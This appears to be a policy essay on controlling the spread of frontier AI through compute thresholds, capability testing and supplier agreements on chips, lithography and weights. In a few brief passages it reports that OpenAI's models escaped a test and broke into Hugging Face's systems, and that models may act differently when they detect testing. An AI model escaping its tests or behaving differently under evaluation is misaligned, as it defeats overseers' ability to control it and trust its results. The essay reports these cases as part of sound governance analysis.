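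Belfield makes the case for drawing the line by the number of operations used to train a model. He accepts that regulating abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen it. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it. A limit based on this count would also exempt nearly everyone, since only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year.

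A compute threshold misses small, specialised models such as Urbina's, which are dangerous because of what they were built to do. It can also miss large general ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell outside SB 53's definition, even though American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warned that better methods might allow riskier models to fall below the threshold.

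### What better methods do to a fixed number

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then need:

operations after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

After two years, that is 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. Egan estimates a slower decline, with a halving every eight months. The table shows both estimates and the number of H100-class chips needed for a 90-day run.

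| Years later | Operations, sixfold a year | Chips | Operations, halving every eight months | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 1 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for the run falls below the European threshold after about 15 months, and at the slower rate after about 27. Two years of sixfold annual gains would cut the cost of renting the chips from roughly $140 million to $4 million. These rates are averages, and a state that does not know the newest methods benefits later. The decline can also be faster. If Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, the European threshold would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched it five months later.

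In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts them under the higher threshold. According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require so much of it. A limit on single runs would not cover the experiments that made an efficient run possible.

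Some readers saw a problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough, or already are. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guesses that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. His point is fair for today's best model, but another year of sixfold efficiency gains would lower the figure to 1.7 × 10^25.

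The 20 per cent limit on enrichment that suppliers set in 1978 is still the same amount of separative work away from a bomb. Better centrifuges make that work cheaper, as better chips make computing operations cheaper, but no invention changes how much work it takes to go from 20 to 90 per cent, or how much uranium-235 an explosion needs. In AI, better methods also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed number of operations produces more capability every year.

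### Computing spent when a model runs

A training threshold also leaves out the operations that users spend on running the finished model. They can let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third as many as training. Suppose a model with a trillion weights finds a working attack on some piece of software in one attempt out of 100, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens:

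one attempt = 2 × 10^12 × 10^5 = 2 × 10^17 operations

500 attempts = 10^20 operations

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 per cent

The 500 attempts together take a millionth of the computation in a training run of 10^26 operations. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true chance of success would be lower. Making repeated attempts also needs a quick way to check each answer. An attacker can test an exploit on a spare computer in seconds, but someone designing a physical weapon has to build and test it.

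Daley concludes that training compute is a defensible warning sign for now but not "a permanent proxy", partly because reasoning at run time can add abilities without further training. A supplier can limit run-time computing by withholding chips, or by hosting the model and counting each customer's tokens. It cannot limit someone who already has the weights and a few servers.

### Measuring what the model can do

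In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, measured at the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Lower loss is better, and developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods as well as more chips.

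Kaplan objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. 机器之心 gives the figures, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss. A cap on pretraining might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the table supports its objection regardless. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index have risen almost twice as fast as before since about April 2024, roughly when developers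 turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

The other option is to test the finished model for the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how this works. A developer names in advance an ability it would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. A supplier could share any model that stayed below the line and withhold the rest.

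Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The best estimate is that the model adds 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could be from about 5 to 35. If the line were at 15 points, the developer could not tell whether the model was above or below it.

A test result suggesting that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder to trust than one showing that it has it, because the test shows only that the model did not do something with the tools and time available, while a supplier needs to know that it cannot. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by upper limits on risk, and argues that the tests that can establish those limits are running out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judged that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that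 governments and developers expected of them. Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored highest for this awareness.

Outsiders cannot check a capability as easily as inspectors can check uranium. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees. A foreign government is much less likely to give a supplier's evaluators that kind of access to its laboratory.

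Testing before release can also come too late. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, as well as powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

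Even a perfect test would not solve the whole problem, because a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing and attacking it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners because of that ability, so whether their access was acceptable depended on who they were.

### The identity of the user

Nuclear suppliers had the same difficulty with plutonium, so they put conditions on the recipient instead. The United States already does something similar by keeping lists of approved chip buyers in the Emirates and of organisations approved for Mythos 5.

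Such a rule lets a trusted hospital have the best model and denies it to a hostile army, as most governments want, but it also excludes harmless hospitals in distrusted countries. It fails when users hide who they are, as smugglers do with shell companies and people who distill models do with fraudulent accounts, or when a trusted user later decides to misuse the model. These failures matter least for hosted access, which a supplier can withdraw at once, and most for weights, which it cannot take back.

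### Chips, data centres and weights on the two dimensions

Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions, distinguishability and integration, help explain why inspectors could make up for the lack of a line between benign and dangerous use in nuclear technology but may not be able to do so with AI. Their data set covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leaves out components such as microprocessors, so applying the two dimensions to AI components extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. However, they expected most of the technologies they left out to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

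| Component | Telling the uses apart | Integration | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Very hard: the same part does both kinds of work and can switch in minutes | High: millions of units across many industries | Dead zone |
| Large data centres | Hard: the building is visible but the work is not | High at shared sites, lower at a site used only for training | Dead zone, near its edge |
| Model weights | Very hard: a little more training can change a model's purpose | High: extra copies cost almost nothing | Deep in the dead zone |

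Vaynman and Volpe treat a low price per extra unit as one of the things that make a technology spread. A large data centre costs billions, which limits the number of sites, but one site may hold commercial, scientific and military work at once. Daley seems right to place such clusters between fixed missiles, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Keeping frontier training in a separate building would make the site more like an enrichment plant, because an inspector there would see little else.

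For AI as a whole, Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to negotiate limits on military uses to fail. Any sign of a military purpose would probably lie deep in the software, so inspectors would need to see how a system works inside. States would refuse, because the same algorithms might run many of their other weapons and industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggest governments could limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, without having to show each other any chips, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

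Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that rules on behaviour let other states respond only after the damage is done. Such rules also give a supplier little guidance, because it has to decide whether to ship an item before anyone has misused it. They suit hosted access better, because a host can watch what customers do and stop them.

### A line that governments revise

A line can be useful even if it does not follow from physics. The 20 per cent limit on uranium enrichment is itself partly a convention, since practical warheads need much higher enrichment. Governments could agree on a provisional threshold, measured in computing operations, apply it only to very large training runs, and revise it on a fixed schedule. Hospitals, banks and nearly all other users would be unaffected. Vaynman and Volpe's theory leaves some room for this. When the military and civilian uses of a niche technology are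 hard to tell apart, they expect agreements to cover a narrow part of it that inspectors can check. Very large training runs at dedicated sites might be such a part.

California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, which could help keep thresholds consistent across governments. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited reach but says its value depends on whether the state keeps the definition up to date.

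A yearly review is probably too slow. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold is off by a factor of two in less than five months and by a factor of six at the next review. In California, the legislature must then still act on the recommendation. Daley wants short cycles of joint testing and revision, and contrasts them with the two decades scientists took to develop monitoring for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

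Governments would also have to agree on whether to raise or lower the compute threshold over time. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 as a threshold meant to rise, so that it would always cover only a few of the largest systems. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower one, 10^25. A threshold that rises to keep up with the leading developers stops covering older abilities. Lowering it would keep the same dangerous ability covered, but after three years of sixfold gains it would have to cover runs on 150 chips, so it would no longer be narrow.

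David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raises this objection to a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. He warned in October that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that this figure is wrong for most of Anthropic's models. But Sacks is right that the threshold would cover more companies over time. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford.

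Lawmakers can spare start-ups by adding a revenue test, as California did. This test does not help a supplier decide what to withhold from other countries, because a foreign state's laboratory may have no revenue.

This approach also depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in very large training runs. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites, and both have begun to happen. If new abilities still appear first in the largest runs, a threshold set below the size of those runs gives governments some time. With algorithmic efficiency growing sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the first developer to reach an ability with 10^26 operations, and anyone who repeated the work in the next 15 months. After that, a developer could train an equally capable model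 without crossing the threshold.

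## Which suppliers would have to agree

One willing seller is enough to supply a state that most suppliers refuse, even when a component has few makers and a long lead time. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded it by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The machines were on the embargo list, but the sellers misdescribed them in their export papers.

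### Why Moscow helped Washington

The Soviet Union also wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, so nuclear suppliers had help that COCOM never had. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Germany, might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The two superpowers formed a tacit partnership to prevent this and began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, which led to the NPT in 1968. Each already had its own weapons and plants, so it gave up some sales and influence but no military strength by holding back.

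In 1946, about twenty years before the NPT, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz summarises an analysis by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons.

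China's position in AI resembles the Soviet position at both dates. It is years behind in lithography and memory, as the Soviet Union was in 1946, so an agreement to withhold them would preserve a rival's lead. It is only months behind in models, and it might gain from keeping the most dangerous ones away from everyone else. But American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, so Beijing has little reason to help enforce them.

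China's consent already matters as much as America's for withholding weights and training methods, because Chinese developers publish both. Suppliers of hardware can withhold it effectively without China's agreement for now, but not if Huawei starts exporting good chips in large numbers.

### Six governments

| Component | Governments that would have to agree | What their companies contribute |
|---|---|---|
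| EUV machines | Netherlands, Germany, United States | ASML's assembly, Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers, Cymer's light source |
| Immersion scanners | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | ASML's machines, Zeiss's lenses, Nikon's competing machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix and Samsung, Micron |
| AI chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Most designs, TSMC's factories, Samsung's smaller contract business |
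| Large data centres | The chip suppliers and the host country | Chips, then land and power |

Apart from the countries that host data centres, the list has six governments, all friendly to the United States, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48. A group this small should find it easier to agree, but its members do not have the same legal powers.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by Allen and Goldston, compared those powers in 2025. It sorts export controls into four kinds:

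| Control on | United States | Its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can list any item, for one country if it likes | Can list chips and chipmaking equipment, but generally not for China alone |
| Named buyers | A long blacklist that includes Huawei | None in the EU except through sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Uses | Covers advanced chipmaking in China | Covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, possibly more in the EU |
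| Services by citizens and companies | Covers support for advanced chipmaking in China | Covers weapons of mass destruction only |

South Korea and Taiwan partly fill the last gap with separate laws that protect industrial technology. In June 2025, after CSIS wrote, Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its own blacklist.

The EU cannot order its members to control chipmaking equipment. Each member may do so itself on grounds of public security, and the Netherlands used that power in June 2023. Japan relied on a trade law from 1949 to require licences for 23 types of equipment. Since both governments found the authority they needed in existing law, CSIS concludes that missing legal powers cannot fully explain why allies lag behind Washington, and that willingness and enforcement also matter.

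Japan and the Netherlands announced their planned export controls in March 2023, but the rules took effect only in July and September, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from those two countries.

A control on listed goods alone is also easy to avoid. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. The United States closes this kind of gap with its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, but no ally has a comparable rule. Since December 2024 the American rule has covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, including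 chips made on American machines. CSIS points out that practically every chip fits this description.

A Dutch or Japanese minister who considers withholding a machine from China has to expect retaliation, whereas the states that nuclear suppliers refused could rarely retaliate. China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that give it economic weapons, including controls that apply abroad and its own blacklist. According to Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it has used its hold over critical minerals to respond to American controls and tariffs and to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan.

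### Why Wassenaar has not done the job

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, would be the obvious place to agree on a common list. Its 42 members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. They include five of the six governments above, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can add an item only by consensus and usually only once a year, and CSIS estimates that the process can take up to three years. Nvidia got round two versions of the American chip rules in about that time. The founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China. Russia is also a member, and SIPRI reports that it has been vetoing additions to the control lists of Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the group that covers missiles. The vetoes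 do less harm to the nuclear group, because enrichment and reprocessing plants have been on its list for decades, whereas the important entries for AI hardware are new.

The United States has also weakened the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to its meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on updates to its lists, as they did in December 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). When Russia blocks a proposal, other members can adopt it at home, an approach called "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* traces this approach to controls that individual members introduced in 2024 and to an American framework of that September. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced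 computing chips and equipment for inspecting EUV lithography masks to the EU's list, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports. Willing governments can therefore end up with similar lists, but they have no common rule on who may buy the listed goods, and each can grant a licence that another would refuse.

Admitting China would not solve this, because China would then have a veto too. Admission also needs the consent of every member, and a diplomat quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) expected Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan to have different views on it.

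### Pressure in place of agreement

The United States could instead extend its own rules to its allies' companies, as the MATCH Act would do for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, citing Politico). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) adds that the EU was already preparing its response in case the bill passed.

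The Dutch object to the method more than to the aim. They have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that in June 2026 they joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that they lobbied Congress against the export bill. EUV machines are the best candidate for withholding, and withholding them depends on Dutch licensing officials. Nothing suggests that The Hague would start selling them to China out of anger, but Washington is using up Dutch goodwill by trying to restrict older scanners, of which China already has hundreds.

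### Four proposals for a supplier agreement

Four proposals are more formal. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the name and bargain of Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Hendrycks and colleagues include nonproliferation in a wider strategy for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). The fourth is Article VI of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

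| Proposal | What suppliers withhold | From whom | What they offer in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | AI chips, large amounts of cloud computing, weights of high-risk models | States outside the agreement | Subsidised use of frontier models, reserved computing capacity, help with building local skills, cash |
| Belfield | Large quantities of the best AI chips, and the equipment to make them | States that an international agency has not certified | Permission to buy the chips, once certified |
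| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI chips and the means of making them, dangerous weights | Terrorists and small pariah states | No payment; every major power is safer |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | States outside the treaty | Monitored chips, and no attack for having them |

O'Keefe expects the first version to look like a new COCOM, with the United States and its democratic allies at the core and most other states free to join if they regulate frontier AI at home. The benefits for poorer members have to be generous, but a state must not be able to take its chips or weights and leave. Hosted access meets that condition best of the options on O'Keefe's list, since the supplier can switch it off. O'Keefe also warns that poorer countries think similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.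 The prospect of a Chinese alternative has become a bigger problem since 2024, because a government that dislikes the terms can now download Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Belfield's plan needs only five governments to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would begin with a register of chips, which could start with reports from six companies, and then add audits and security features on the chips. The last step would be to withhold chips from uncertified states. Belfield expects suppliers to stay in the agreement because they will have regulated their own developers and will not want to equip a "compute haven" that undercuts them. The sanction should work because chips go out of date so fast that a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

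US policy on chip sales to the Emirates is a bad sign for this plan. Belfield expected Gulf states to resent having to earn their chips through regulation, but in July 2026 the United States dropped its security conditions for approved Emirati buyers. Suppliers are tempted to relax their terms to make sales, and an international agency could certify strictly only if suppliers withheld chips from anyone it refused to certify.

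Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to the bargain of 1968, because they expect China to help guard the technology. They think the great powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, and they reserve withholding for actors whom threats may not deter. If the United States guards its chips like fissile material, they argue, China may do the same out of self-interest. They cite as precedent the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Soviet weapons material after 1991. This is the most plausible account of why China would cooperate, but it does not fit the present controls, which are aimed at China. Their own example of smuggling is a buyer in Singapore who sends chips on to China. China would probably want relief from those controls before it helped to guard chips against anyone else.

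The draft treaty goes furthest. An international agency would track every AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre and would have to authorise each sale. It would presume against selling chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Between members, it would presume that chip sales should go ahead, but would judge each equipment sale, with no presumption either way, by the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that the two are treated differently because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a state that joined, built factories and then withdrew could make chips for many more. The nuclear guidelines treat a reactor's fuel and an enrichment plant differently for much the same reason.

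Members would also accept limits themselves. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility, and nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed in the data-centre example, would need about five years to reach that limit. Unlike any supplier club, the treaty would therefore have no privileged class entitled to train frontier models. The United States and China would both have to stop training them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later and fuller version, relies less on a central agency and leaves more of the verification to the leading powers. That makes it easier to imagine but more dependent on the same two governments.

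### The case against the nuclear framework

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reject the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", and argue that a cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input. They give three differences between nuclear technology and AI, some better supported by the evidence than others.

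Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. Withholding chips would therefore do more harm than withholding enrichment technology, because nearly every buyer of chips has a good reason to want them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes, but that line was never so sharp, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. States could tolerate being refused enrichment technology because they could buy the fuel, and many users of AI can likewise make do with a hosted model.

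The fact that chips have many uses also matters less if the control is narrow. Belfield and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the best AI chips were less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The share must be higher after two years of rapid growth, but a rule on these chips still would not cover phones, cars or most computers.

The second difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is excludability, or how far suppliers can keep others from an input. They contrast chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which they describe as specialised minerals that few places have. But both materials are made in plants, not mined, so nuclear restraint also depended on controlling manufactured equipment, and Kemp found that most states could eventually make that equipment themselves. By this standard an EUV machine is more excludable than a centrifuge, though published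 weights and methods are not excludable at all. Horowitz and Kahn are right that the hardware lead is temporary. They ask what governments will do with the time that export controls give them, which is a better question than whether the controls can last for ever.

The third difference is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This is mostly true, but it counts both for and against withholding. If value is gradual, suppliers gain something by holding back most of the chips, even when smugglers move the rest. The argument is stronger against controls on abilities, because a state that only wants working exploits does not need the most advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. The draft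 treaty treats this case as the one that should decide policy, so the two sides disagree more about where AI is heading than about export controls.

Horowitz and Kahn's preferred models for AI are bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for things that many people already have. Such bodies would help with most uses of AI, but they would not help a supplier decide whether to ship a lithography machine.

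Hatz gives such critics a different answer. After reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz concludes that many of them do not need the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others revive ambitious ideas on the grounds that governments once took similar ones seriously. Others use the comparison to learn what will fail, which makes the differences between the technologies useful. For instance, the many critiques of an "IAEA for AI" have moved researchers away from copying the agency and towards controls on hardware.

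This is a good defence of making the comparison, but it doesn't answer most of Horowitz and Kahn's case, because they object to copying nuclear institutions and Hatz largely agrees with them. The sample also favours the analogy. Hatz left out works that discussed it without studying a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably excluded some writers who had considered the analogy and found little use in it.

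### The complaint from outside the group

Belfield concedes that a chip agreement would be criticized, like the NPT, for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. The complaint has a weaker legal basis for AI, because states refused chips have no equivalent of Article IV to cite. It may be stronger politically, because the NPT at least gave non-nuclear-weapon states a promise in return for their restraint, whereas nobody has asked the states refused chips to agree to anything about them.

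Governments outside the group have treated this as a question of access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power is most lacking. In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a "global licensing system centered on Washington", in which a country might need White House approval to train its own frontier models. By December 2026, Chinese commentators could also quote a US ally. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, opens with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the MATCH Act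 "extremely unwise".

Beijing's own conduct on minerals weakens its case for open trade. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which the American rule of November 2026 brought under licensing, have a stronger complaint. The nuclear criteria are based mainly on a state's own record, but this rule restricts whole countries for what some of their traders might do. Washington has also bargained with export controls in trade talks with China. SIPRI warns that this erodes the trust on which joint controls depend. If a government will give up a control in return for a commercial concession, others will doubt that the item was ever too dangerous to sell.

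One remedy is to let more states in. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a version of this called NPT+. A limited number of states would hold advanced AI under agreed norms of use and share the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt this approach would work as well for AI as it did for nuclear weapons.

Older supplier groups have won over critics by admitting them as members. India and Mexico once objected that export control regimes blocked their access to advanced technology, but both later applied to and joined several. Malaysia and Singapore supply little that an AI group would want to withhold, but smugglers send chips through both countries, and customs officers there are better placed to stop the shipments than officials in Washington.
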